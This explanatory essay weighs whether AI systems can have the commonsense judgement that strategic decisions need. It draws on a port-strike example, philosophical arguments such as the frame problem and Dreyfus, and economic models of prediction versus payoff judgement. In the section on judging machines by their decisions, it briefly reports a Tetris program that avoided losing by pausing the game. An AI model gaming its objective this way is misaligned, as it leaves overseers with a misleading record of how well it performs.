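# Whether AI systems will lack the commonsense judgement that strategic decisions need

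## The claim and its parts

Commonsense judgement is the ability to see what matters in an unfamiliar situation, notice when the usual rule does not apply, and weigh goals that cannot be measured on the same scale. A strategic decision, such as whether to enter a war or buy a rival company, is a choice with large, lasting and uncertain consequences, few close precedents, and other parties who may react. Many strategists, philosophers and management scholars hold that strategic decisions need commonsense judgement, that capable people have it, and that machines do not. The claim matters for delegation, which means giving an AI system a part in a decision, whether it advises, acts subject to a person's veto, or acts without review.

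A labour dispute at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach is the kind of case people have in mind. *Strike Threat Looms at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 about 250 security guards were threatening to walk out. They made up 2% of their union's workforce at the ports. But they guarded six terminals that handle more than half of the cargo, and thousands of dockworkers, clerks and foremen on separate contracts were likely to honour their picket lines.

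An importer might use routing software that ranks ports by price and transit time. The software also has a field for labour risk, and because the main West Coast dockworkers' contract runs through 2028, it recommends Long Beach as usual. A manager who has heard about the guards sees that the contract date is irrelevant. The six terminals handle about 85% of Long Beach's cargo but only a third of Los Angeles's, so the manager pays a little more to book an unaffected terminal in Los Angeles, across the harbour. This is an override, a human decision to set aside a machine's recommendation. Psychologists call the kind of fact that prompted it a broken-leg cue, meaning a rare but decisive fact that the statistical rule leaves out.

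Permanently moving a company's imports to another coast is a strategic decision, unlike routing one week's cargo. The move ties up money in warehouses and rail contracts for years, and ports, unions and competitors can all respond. S&P Global (2024) quoted West Coast port employers as saying that repeated union action was pushing companies to divert cargo to the Gulf and East coasts.

### What goes into the judgement

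The manager's choice depends on several abilities that people rarely distinguish. One is background knowledge, of which Lenat (1995) gave examples: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is normally visible but their heart is not, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Textbooks omit such facts because every reader already knows them.

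Knowing a great deal is no help without a sense of relevance, the ability to pick out the few facts that matter to a decision. The manager never considers the depth of the harbour or the colour of the cranes. The question of how a machine could ignore such facts without first examining each one is close to what philosophers call the frame problem.

Commonsense judgement also includes recognising exceptions. *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022) illustrates this with a drawing of two monsters running down a tunnel. Most people see a hostile monster chasing a frightened one, although the two faces are identical. When told that the monsters are practising a dance, they revise the whole story at once. Everyday conclusions hold by default, but a new fact can overturn them, as the guards' dispute overturned the inference from a contract that runs to 2028.

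Reading other people's intentions also matters. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) list a working model of what others know, can do and care about among the abilities a trustworthy AI would need. Nearly everything the public heard about the port talks came from the employers, who said that the union had hardly moved. They may have been right, but they also had a reason to say so during a negotiation, and a sensible manager would give their account less weight because of it.

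The last part is weighing goals. Lenat and Marcus point out that a question such as which college to attend may have several answers that are good in different ways and cannot be compared on a single scale. The importer is weighing money against empty shelves in December and a long relationship with a terminal operator. Economists use "judgement" more narrowly to mean payoff judgement, which is working out how good or bad each outcome of an action would be. They distinguish it from prediction, which is using the information one has to fill in missing information, such as the probability of a strike.

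A system could have extensive background knowledge but judge relevance poorly, or infer intentions well but weigh goals badly. A test of one ability is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Four versions of the claim

Military writers have made the claim most bluntly. "Machines lack any understanding about why any of their predictions matter," wrote Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They argued that machines have the advantage in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals well defined, while people have the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and the judgements hard. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, went further, arguing that AI cannot reliably help people understand the strategic environment, let alone replace them. Such statements can mean at least four different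 things, and evidence against one may not count against another.

The impossibility version is that machines can never have commonsense judgement, perhaps because it comes from having a body and something to lose. A machine that handled unfamiliar strategic decisions as well as good human deciders, for years and without human guidance, would refute this. Failures by existing machines do little to support it, because the claim also covers machines that nobody has built. A defender can always reply that the successful machine only behaves as if it had judgement, but this makes the claim untestable, and the claim then no longer predicts worse decisions.

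The more modest, present-methods version of the claim is that machines might have judgement one day, but today's way of building them will not produce it. Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that language models learn to produce plausible text rather than correct text, and that trustworthy AI would need to combine them with a system that reasons step by step from explicit knowledge. In one of their examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, but when asked whether he dies during it, answered that there was no way to know. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) repeated their criticism of language models.

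Good decisions by current systems in situations too new to appear in their training data would count against the present-methods version, as would error rates that kept falling from one generation to the next. But present methods keep changing. A language model that writes a program to check its own answer is already part of the way to the hybrid that Lenat and Marcus asked for, so anyone who holds this version in 2026 has to say which method they mean.

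The reliability version of the claim is that machines have some commonsense judgement, but good human decision-makers have it more dependably. Experiments can help test this by giving people and machines the same decisions with the same information, and having graders score the answers without knowing who wrote them. The people should include strong performers such as superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. If the machine scored as well as they did or better, that would count against the claim, but only if its worst mistakes were no worse than theirs. A system that usually decides better than most managers may still be the wrong one to put in charge if, once a year, it makes a serious mistake that no manager would make.

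The standing version is that a machine could have all the skill a decision needs and still lack the standing or the responsibility to make it. Choi takes this view of ethics, arguing that AI systems should never serve as moral authorities and that learning to behave ethically gives a machine no more authority over people than it gives one person over others. High test scores cannot refute this. A convincing argument that standing comes from competence alone could weaken it, as could a working arrangement in which some person or body answers for a machine's decision as fully as a board answers for its chief executive's.

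### From hand-written rules to text

The wish to give machines common sense is nearly as old as AI research. In late 1958, at a conference in Teddington, England, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would take advice in the form of plain statements. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) defines a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

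McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The program starts from statements in formal logic: I am at my desk, the desk is at home, the car is at home, and home and the airport are both in the county. One rule allows walking within a walkable area, and another allows someone at the car to drive within a drivable area. Given the goal of being at the airport, the program deduces that I should walk to the car and drive, and it issues the first step as a command.

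Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher in the audience, called the idea half-baked. He objected that the program took no account of the time, that a taxi might be cheaper, and that the traveller might do better to cancel the flight. His main objection was that a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would need a way to pick out the relevant ones. He did not think any program could do this with all the facts in the universe for whatever problem came along, though he conceded that people often fail at it too. McCarthy replied that the toy example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make it easy to scale up.

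Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was a long test of that hope. Its staff read ordinary sentences and asked what a reader must already know to understand them. For example, in a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns do not. The staff wrote each such fact as a logical rule that holds by default but allows exceptions. Lenat and Marcus put the total at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years of work.

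Searching all that knowledge proved as hard as Bar-Hillel had feared. Cyc's general-purpose reasoning engine timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off and relied on about 1,100 specialised shortcuts. Communications of the ACM reported that Cyc found clients in military and medical work. But Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Yuxi Liu's assessment that the project cost $200 million and never produced the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting.

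Researchers designed puzzles that they thought could be solved only with common sense. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the solver must say who "they" are. Leora Morgenstern, who worked on these puzzles, told Communications of the ACM that the statistics of huge text collections turned out to contain the information needed to solve them. Morgenstern did not accept that programs using those statistics therefore had common sense.

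Choi argues that logic failed because people have to supply the concepts and rules in advance and cannot list enough of them, whereas ordinary language already covers whatever people talk about. Choi's group collected 1.3 million commonsense statements in plain English and trained a language model on them. Given the sentence "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches", the model inferred that Gary might want to start a fire, although the collection did not cover stacking kindling. Researchers then extracted a similar collection from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and Choi reports that this collection was larger, more diverse and of higher quality than the human-written one. GPT-3 had learned from text much of what Cyc's staff had typed in by hand.

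GPT-3 unaided reached 52.3% accuracy by human standards on everyday moral questions, such as recognising that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. A model that Choi's colleagues trained on 1.7 million examples of people's ethical judgements reached 80 to 92%. Both systems are now old, but the results fit the point that AI systems can acquire the parts of judgement separately, with background knowledge coming before the ability to weigh norms.

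### Language models, agents and the trouble with checking

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions, rather than giving a single answer. It might search the news, read the results, write a short program and send a message, choosing each step based on the last.

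This makes the manager's advantage in the importer story smaller. Crude routing software misses the guards' dispute, but an agent can read the same article the manager read, though it might not think to look for it. The agent can also make a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely an outcome is if some other event happens, such as the chance of a shutdown if Friday's talks fail. With the right permissions, it can rebook the containers too.

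By December 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results refute the old complaint that language models match patterns and cannot reason through many steps. The claim about strategic decisions might still be true, because proving a theorem is a verifiable task, meaning that people or programs can check the result reliably and with little effort. Developers can train a model on vast numbers of attempts and reward the ones that pass. A team of agents can fail a thousand times in private and publish the one success. The goal is also fixed before the work begins.

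The port dispute had no such check. gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026) reported on November 21 that the two sides had settled and averted the strike, so a manager who had moved the cargo had paid for nothing. Suppose that moving the cargo costs $100,000 and that a strike would cost $500,000 if the cargo stayed put. Moving it then makes sense whenever the chance of a strike is above 100,000/500,000, or 20%. A settlement is quite possible whether that chance is 5% or 60%, so the outcome doesn't show whether moving the cargo was a mistake.

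Two years earlier a similar bet had gone the other way. Maritime Professional's *Shippers Race to Find Alternatives as US Port Strike Looms* (2024) described how companies that feared a strike on the East and Gulf coasts imported early, shifted goods to the West Coast and even paid for air freight. That strike did happen, and S&P Global reported that it ended after three days. A few hundred cases like these would show who estimates the odds well, but strategic decisions seldom come in such numbers. People also dispute both the costs and the odds, and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. This makes it hard to train a machine to decide well, and just as hard for an executive to learn from experience.

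## Philosophical arguments that machines lack judgement

Since the 1960s, philosophers have tried to show that machines must lack judgement because of what they are or how they work. They aimed most of these arguments at programs that reason from hand-written facts and rules, so the arguments' relevance today depends largely on whether they also apply to systems that learn from examples.

### The frame problem

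John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original frame problem in 1969, when they were trying to represent actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example in which someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from a house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. But if a program has only one rule about how painting changes colour and another about how moving changes position, it can conclude only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving the object changed its colour.

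The obvious fix is to add a statement for each property that an action doesn't change. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would then need almost 100,000 statements, nearly one for every pairing of an action with a property. Researchers wanted a single default rule instead, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they changed. Such a rule needs exceptions, for example when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express it, because a new fact in classical logic never cancels an earlier conclusion. Researchers have since more or less solved the technical problem by developing logics that allow exceptions.

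Philosophers also used the name "frame problem" for a wider problem, which is how any reasoner knows what matters. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* explains it with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb, so it pulls out the wagon that the battery is sitting on. The bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot has that fact in its memory but doesn't use it in making the plan. The second robot deduces the side effects of its plans, and the bomb explodes when it has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third can label side effects as relevant or irrelevant, and it sits outside the room listing thousands of irrelevant ones until the bomb goes off.

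Better prediction would not have saved the robot's battery, because the robot would still have had to find the one probability that mattered. Dennett imagines giving it the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon and a 0.999996 chance that the room contains no live elephants. A person or machine with an excellent forecasting record can likewise fail by forecasting the wrong thing.

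The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the problem harder by arguing that, in principle, anything could be relevant to anything else. Taking a cup out of a cupboard matters to a robot making tea because the robot can now fill the cup. It matters to a robot cleaning the cupboard because it exposes the shelf. The argument against machine judgement then goes like this:

1. Deciding well in open-ended situations means using the few facts that matter without examining all the others.
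2. Which facts matter depends on the context, so nobody can list them in advance.
3. A machine can pick out the relevant facts only by following rules. It would need more rules to recognise which context it was in, and so on without end.
4. Therefore no machine can decide well in open-ended situations.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a machine has to follow rules about relevance. Dennett called the frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI". Human brains cope with it somehow, which shows that a physical process can do so.

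Language models use a process called attention. In the puzzle about the councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, a model processing "they" computes a score for each earlier word by multiplying together lists of numbers that come from training. It converts each score s into a weight, e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the words. If "councilmen" scored 4, "demonstrators" 1 and "permit" 0, and there were no other words, the weights would be about 94%, 5% and 2%, so "councilmen" would have by far the most influence on the next step of the calculation. Real models repeat this many times with different learned scores.

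Nobody writes a rule to decide which words are relevant, and the computer calculates the relevance scores in parallel, so there is no endless chain of rules. Shakeri (2026) concedes this in *The Metaphysics We Train* but argues that machines lack judgement for other reasons.

Attention draws on what the model learned in training, but it works only on the text in front of the model, so it can't help an agent that never opens the article about the port guards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the hard part is realising that they matter.

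A sense of relevance learned from old text may also mislead in a situation that no text describes. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a similar "prediction frame problem", in which language models are limited to their original training data because they cannot keep learning as they go. Agents that read current news have partly overcome this, although reading a new fact is not the same as acquiring a new sense of what is important. The frame problem therefore does not prove that machines can never have commonsense judgement. Whether present methods can produce it remains open, and only tests on unfamiliar cases can settle that question.

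In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, Miracchi (2020) restated the problem in a way that does not depend on rules, arguing that people respond to what things mean, while computers respond only to the form of symbols. For example, when a colleague invites you to dinner, you know to bring a gift, however the invitation is worded and whether it comes by email or in conversation. The gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. Miracchi held that formal processing could imitate such understanding only in narrow settings, and that this was why AI systems were so brittle.

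That prediction has held up poorly. Language models can handle dinner invitations in almost any wording, and their results on everyday questions are further evidence against the prediction. Miracchi was in any case optimistic that engineers would eventually build machines that use relevant information intelligently, if they considered a machine's body and surroundings as well as its program.

### Dreyfus on skill

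Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls students from MIT's AI laboratory saying that philosophers had had 2,000 years to understand intelligence and that it was now the engineers' turn. Dreyfus thought the engineers were repeating an old philosophical mistake by treating all understanding as knowledge of facts and rules.

Dreyfus countered this with the work of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people deal with the world mainly through practised skill. Someone leaving a room just goes out, without thinking of the door as an object with certain properties. Someone who knows a city well differs from a newcomer because experience has changed how the streets look to them, not because they have memorised more facts about it.

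Dreyfus treats everyday understanding as a skill of this kind. He argues that it depends on having a body with needs and being involved in particular situations, and that nobody can fully restate it as facts and rules. He concludes that computers cannot have this understanding because they work by facts and rules.

Marvin Minsky, who ran the MIT laboratory, hoped that a few million facts would be enough, and proposed sorting them into descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party. Dreyfus replied that the program would need a second description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and a third to recognise when to use the second. Cyc, which held many more facts, was close to a direct test of Minsky's proposal, and the result was much as Dreyfus would have expected.

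Dreyfus also criticised the robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT, which kept no internal map and reacted directly to what their sensors picked up. Dreyfus considered them an important advance, but objected that they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, as ants do, and never had to cope with a change in what mattered.

But computers do not have to work from written facts and rules. Neural networks learn from examples instead. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay from the late 1980s, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote that networks had escaped the worst mistake of rule-based AI, because a network does not need a theory of what it is learning about. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn what typical ones do and how to handle them without any theory of physics. In *Dreyfus on AI*, Sharkey complains that Dreyfus was too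 receptive to neural networks.

The brothers' remaining doubt was about generalisation. A network has to treat new cases as the same type as old ones, but there can be more than one way to define the type. The sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the gap grows by one each time. People mostly agree about which continuations are reasonable. The brothers argued that a machine that shared this sense across everyday life would also have to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that could be injured.

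Language models suggest that a machine can acquire common sense from text. A model's training text records what billions of people with bodies found similar, reasonable or worth mentioning, and by learning to continue that text, the model picks up much of the same sense second-hand. The brothers did not consider this possibility, and it undercuts their claim that a machine would need a body of its own.

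The argument is stronger for skills that people rarely put into words. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) calls models trained on recordings of real robot movements an advance, though it still holds that physical limits and bodily costs are part of what intelligence is. But a body matters less for deciding on a merger than for cooking, because ministers and chief executives work mostly from reports, figures and conversation. A manager who visits the terminal might notice a mood among the guards that no report mentions, but a company could partly make up for that by having someone write it down.

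Some of Dreyfus's successors think language models make mistakes because they lack bodies. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the models confidently make false statements because they are built to imitate relations between words and do not live in the world those words describe. If that is right, training on more text should not get rid of the errors.

### Smith on reckoning and judgement

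Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, accepted that neural networks capture far more of the world's detail than logic did, but denied that they have judgement. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, Smith imagines seeing a cup of coffee seem to jump two inches into the air. Smith would not believe it and would suspect a blink, a knock to the desk or an earthquake, reasoning that impossible things do not happen, so the perception must be at fault.

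Smith uses the word "reckoning" for what computers do: manipulating representations without understanding what they are about. Judgement, in Smith's sense, requires checking one's picture of the world against the world itself and revising the picture when the two disagree. Smith argues that something will do this properly only if it cares whether its picture is true, and that it cares because a false picture can harm it. Computers have nothing at stake, so on this view they cannot judge.

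The premise about checking seems right, but machines can do at least some checking without caring about anything. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line has corrected its work against something outside itself. Smith could answer that the error message is just another representation.

*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes an example from Smith's 2019 book. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in the drive, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it can't distinguish the stick the user meant from whatever is in the drive. An engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, but a better trickster could forge it. Such a swap would fool a person too, but the person knows there is a right stick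 and would mind if the file went to the wrong one.

Caring about the outcome does not always lead to better decisions, because it can encourage wishful thinking as well as careful checking. An executive who championed a merger has more at stake in it than almost anyone, and may be the last to admit that it is failing. Developers can train a system to check its work even though it suffers nothing when it is wrong. Smith's essay supports the link between stakes and good judgement with examples, not measurements.

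Having a stake bears more directly on responsibility. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that real agency requires the ability to recognise one's actions as one's own and answer for them. It argues that a language model only selects among likely continuations, even when it generates and compares several lines of reasoning. This implies that nobody can hold the model to account for choosing the worse port, not that the model will choose it. The argument therefore supports the standing version of the claim and is one ground for keeping such decisions with people.

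Describing a model as a selector of likely words is also a weaker argument against machine judgement than it seems. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explains that a language model in this strict sense does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Shanahan once wrote that a bare model "does not really know anything", but objects to readers who took this as a dismissal of language models in general. An importer would rely on the larger system, with its search tools and records.

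Shakeri makes a different argument against machine judgement. A model can be 60% confident in one reading of a situation and 40% in another, but in Shakeri's view it cannot recognise that some choices call for commitment rather than calculation, or that some goods have no common measure. Shakeri sees a sign of this in the attention mechanism, where everything competes on a single scale because the weights must add up to 100%.

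Attention weights measure how much one piece of text influences the processing of another, not how much a goal is worth. A model whose weights add up to 100% can still write that two colleges are good in different ways. A literal limit of this kind would rule out weighing goals, which is a large part of commonsense judgement, but Shakeri presents the comparison between attention weights and the worth of goals as an interpretation. The comparison is a reason to test how models handle conflicting goals, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that they must fail.

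Keer objects that the book uses "judgement" too broadly. Sometimes the word means the ability to distinguish a thing from a description of it, and sometimes it means prudence, justice and even virtue. A machine might well acquire that ability without these other qualities.

### Common sense as practical wisdom

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail*, concentrate on prudence. They imagine a cook who carries on making an excellent omelette while the house burns down. The cook may know everything about eggs, and about fire too, but has failed to see what matters. Hasselberger and Lott distinguish completing a task efficiently from engaging in it intelligently, which means deciding when, where, how and why to do it, given everything else one might be doing. Their argument has four steps:

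1. Common sense includes recognising what is most important here and now.
2. This is an ordinary degree of what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which is good judgement about how to live.
3. Being able to perform many separate tasks does not add up to it, just as a Swiss Army knife with more blades is no better at knowing which blade to use.
4. AI systems complete tasks without any grasp of why the tasks are worth doing, so they lack common sense.

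Strategic decisions fit this account well. A government that wants a secure country has to work out along the way what would count as success, just as someone who wants to host a good party or be a good father does. A machine that needs a fixed target before it starts will be of limited use in either case.

The premise about AI systems is out of date. Hasselberger and Lott's main example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go and would keep playing if its data centre caught fire. AlphaZero had no information about fires, whereas a language model was trained on text about thousands of them. If asked about the omelette, its answer will be to turn off the stove and get out.

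However, answering that question is easier than noticing smoke while busy with something else. An agent halfway through a week's work might read a message that makes the work pointless, and still carry on. Hasselberger and Lott's argument implies that agents will fail in this way, and people can check by watching them work. Hasselberger and Lott say it makes no difference whether a machine works as a brain does, so long as it can do the same kinds of intelligent things. They take no position on whether machines could ever be wise.

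These arguments tie a person's values to the life they lead, including their friendships, work and unfinished projects. But an adviser may not need to have such a life to give good advice about it. A financial adviser without children can help parents save for a child's education, provided the adviser knows what the parents want. Much of what the importer's manager knows about a long relationship with a terminal operator may exist only in the manager's head, and a machine will give it no weight unless someone tells the machine about it. Telling it would help, though people sometimes discover what they want only when they have to choose.

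Hasselberger and Lott also reject the idea that engineers could first build a machine as intelligent as a person and then give it good values. Acting intelligently, they argue, involves treating some things as worth pursuing and others as not. If they are right, a machine with a poor sense of what matters will be bad at its job as well as unethical, and employers will notice that it performs badly.

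### Larson on abduction

Hasselberger and Lott cite sceptics including the computer scientist Erik Larson, whose book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) relies on a distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a general rule. If every terminal with striking guards will close, and this terminal's guards are striking, then it will close. Induction extends a pattern, as when someone infers that the terminal will open this Friday because it has opened every Friday this year. Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, goes from a surprising fact to a possible explanation. If the terminal suddenly stops taking bookings for Friday, perhaps a strike is coming. A full yard or a broken crane would also explain it, so the reasoner has to think of the possible explanations and then choose among them.

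Larson argues that understanding everyday life depends on abduction. In his view, hand-written logic automated deduction and machine learning automates induction, but neither can be extended into abduction, and nobody has a third method. He concludes that no known method leads to human-level intelligence. The argument covers only present methods, since somebody might still discover the missing one.

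Choi's language model is already a difficult case for Larson's argument, because it inferred from the kindling and matches that Gary might want to start a fire, which amounts to explaining what Gary was doing. Larson could reply that the model was only extending a pattern, since people often write about kindling and fires together. But how a system learned something does not determine what it has learned. For example, a child who learns addition from examples ends up adding rather than looking up the most similar sum.

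The open problems in mathematics that AI has since solved are stronger evidence, because solving them took ideas that nobody had written down. This counters Larson's argument about thinking of new possibilities, at least in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about choosing among them, because a proof checker rejects the bad ideas. When a rival suddenly cuts its prices, a company has no such checker to determine whether the rival is desperate, has found a cheaper supplier or wants to drive others out of business. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a related argument about the theories that business strategists need.

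### Judging a machine by its decisions

People who rely on a decision may not care about most of these arguments. Shakeri grants that AI performs many tasks well and asks what the machine is really doing when it does so. The importer wants to know whether the cargo will arrive. If a machine with no body, no stake and no commitment to the world chose the better port more often than the manager did, and its mistakes were no worse, the importer would have little reason to prefer the manager's judgement.

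How a machine works internally is still evidence of how it will behave in situations nobody has tried. Hasselberger and Lott mention a program trained to play Tetris that learned to avoid losing by pausing the game. Anyone who saw only its record of never losing would have thought it played very well. Likewise, a good record in ordinary weeks is weak evidence of what booking software will do in the first strike by port guards, and strategic decisions more often resemble the strike. The philosophers' arguments can help testers decide what to check, such as whether an agent notices an important fact that nobody pointed out, or drops a task that has become pointless.

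To prove that machines can never have judgement, an argument would need a premise that is true of every possible machine but not of the human brain. The premise that machines must follow written rules is false even of existing language models. The premise that they lack a body or a stake is true of most of today's systems, but engineers could build a robot that has to protect its own battery, as in Dennett's story. Anyone who says that the robot still wouldn't really care is defending the untestable form of the impossibility version.

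The reliability version depends on how good human judgement is, which none of these arguments establishes. Dennett noted that intelligent people often start plans, such as moving a piano upstairs, and then meet an obstacle they could easily have foreseen.

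## Arguments from economics and strategy research

Economists have mostly studied which part of a decision machines make cheaper, rather than what machines are. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) concluded that recent advances in AI were advances in prediction. They left payoff judgement, which is deciding how much each outcome is worth, to people.

One of their examples is credit card fraud. A bank that knows whether a payment is fraudulent knows whether to approve it. A bank that is unsure also needs to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much by paying a thief. Software can estimate the chance of fraud, but someone at the bank has to put a value on the harm of offending an honest customer.

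### Why a forecast does not settle a decision

The simplest such choice is between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action pays H with probability p and L otherwise, and the safe action pays S whatever happens. Someone who wants the highest average payoff should take the risky action when

pH + (1 − p)L > S

Provided that H is larger than L, this is the same as p > (S − L)/(H − L).

Suppose an importer is thinking of moving its shipments permanently to the East Coast. The move gains $10 million (H) if strikes keep disrupting the West Coast, but loses $2 million (L) if they stop. Staying and keeping extra stock is worth $1 million either way (S). The move makes sense when the chance of continued strikes is above (1 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 25%. If a forecaster puts the chance at 40%, the importer should move, because moving is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2, or $2.8 million on average, compared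 with $1 million for staying.

But the managers may disagree about L. One of them counts the damage to a long relationship with a terminal operator and the loss of experienced staff who won't relocate, and puts L at $8 million. That raises the threshold to 50%, and with a 40% chance of strikes the move loses $0.8 million on average. A more precise forecast of 41% would not help, because the managers are not arguing about the chance of strikes. A forecast of 10% or 60% would help, because it falls on the same side of both managers' thresholds. Someone who has no idea of H, L or S has no threshold, and so cannot use any forecast.

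In Agrawal and colleagues' model, even a perfect forecast can be worthless. The decision-maker knows which futures are possible but needs time and thought to work out whether a risky action would turn out well or badly in each. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, and in each the risky action either gains or loses $10 million. Before thinking it through, the managers consider a gain and a loss equally likely, so the action's expected value is zero in either future. Staying put is worth $2 million, so they would do that whichever future was forecast.

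If the managers have no forecast and do no thinking, the move is worth nothing on average, so they stay and get $2 million. With only a perfect forecast, they know which future is coming but not whether the move would gain or lose in it. The move is still worth nothing on average, so they still stay and get $2 million.

Thinking through the payoffs helps even without a forecast. One time in four, the managers discover that the move gains in both futures, and they make it. Otherwise they stay. Ignoring the cost of thinking, their average payoff is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2, or $4 million. If they also have the forecast, they make the move whenever it gains in the future that is coming, which is half the time, and the average rises to ½ × 10 + ½ × 2, or $6 million.

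So the forecast adds nothing without payoff judgement and adds $2 million with it. Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues showed that prediction and payoff judgement are complements unless payoff judgement is very easy. The exception arises because someone who can quickly think through every possible future has less need to know which one is coming.

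The model covers only a small part of commonsense judgement, because the decision-maker starts with a full list of possible futures and actions. Dennett's first robot failed at drawing up such a list, since it never considered the future in which the bomb came out with the battery. The model also assumes a safe action with a known payoff. A government deciding whether to enter a war may not have one, because staying out is also risky.

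Agrawal and colleagues also doubted that people keep the advantage in the most complex tasks. They speculated that machines could handle common situations, where someone already knows the best action and can program it. Machines could also handle very rare situations, where nobody knows anything better than a standard response, which a machine can follow as well as a person can. People would handle the situations in between, which are too unusual to program but familiar enough to think through. On this view, a machine might be suited to an unprecedented strategic decision, but only because human judgement would add little.

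### The same split in war

Goldfarb and Lindsay applied the economists' argument to war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which match the steps of the OODA loop in military writing (observe, orient, decide and act). On a warship, radar supplies the data, and software might predict a 90% chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. Judgement means deciding how much worse it would be to lose the ship than to shoot down an airliner, and the action is to fire or hold fire.

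Machines took over these steps at different times. Engines and artillery mechanised action in the industrial era, digital sensors later automated much of data collection, and AI is now automating prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that each change created new work for people elsewhere. For example, guided weapons let smaller forces do more, but choosing and coordinating targets required more complex command systems.

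An organisation can automate a whole decision if it can specify the judgement in advance. A commander writes a rule once, and machines apply it thousands of times. Medicine has similar cases, where a diagnosis leads directly to a standard treatment. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so somebody has to make a new judgement each time. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine this difference with the quality of the data to get four cases:

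| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

A task with a clear goal can seem suited to a machine but be risky if the machine has too little relevant data. A weapon with precise orders to destroy enemy tanks may destroy a school bus if its training data included few images of school buses from above. Intelligence work has plenty of data, but the data may stop being relevant when the mission changes, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think a person is needed to notice this.

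They conclude that AI makes people more important in war. Just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter, cheaper predictions should increase demand for people who can decide what to predict and how to act on the predictions. Some of these people would be junior. A corporal with powerful AI tools in a politically sensitive town can do more good or harm than before, and so needs better judgement.

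Enemies would also adapt. If an army's software is good at finding tanks, the enemy has a reason to stop using tanks, feed the software false data, or hide among civilians so that every target is morally disputed. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) therefore expect wars with AI to be longer and less decisive, contrary to the common view that AI will make them faster. They also conclude that AI makes humans more important in war.

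The point about enemies is strong because it applies to strategy generally. Rivals can exploit a company whose pricing software reacts predictably to discounts. But people are predictable too, and generals have often prepared for the previous war. Experiments are needed to determine whether an adversary can fool a machine more easily than a person.

People will not necessarily judge well just because more depends on their judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that judgement is hard, and harder when lives are at stake. Their argument would hold even if most commanders judged badly, as long as machines could not judge at all.

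### Whether machines only predict

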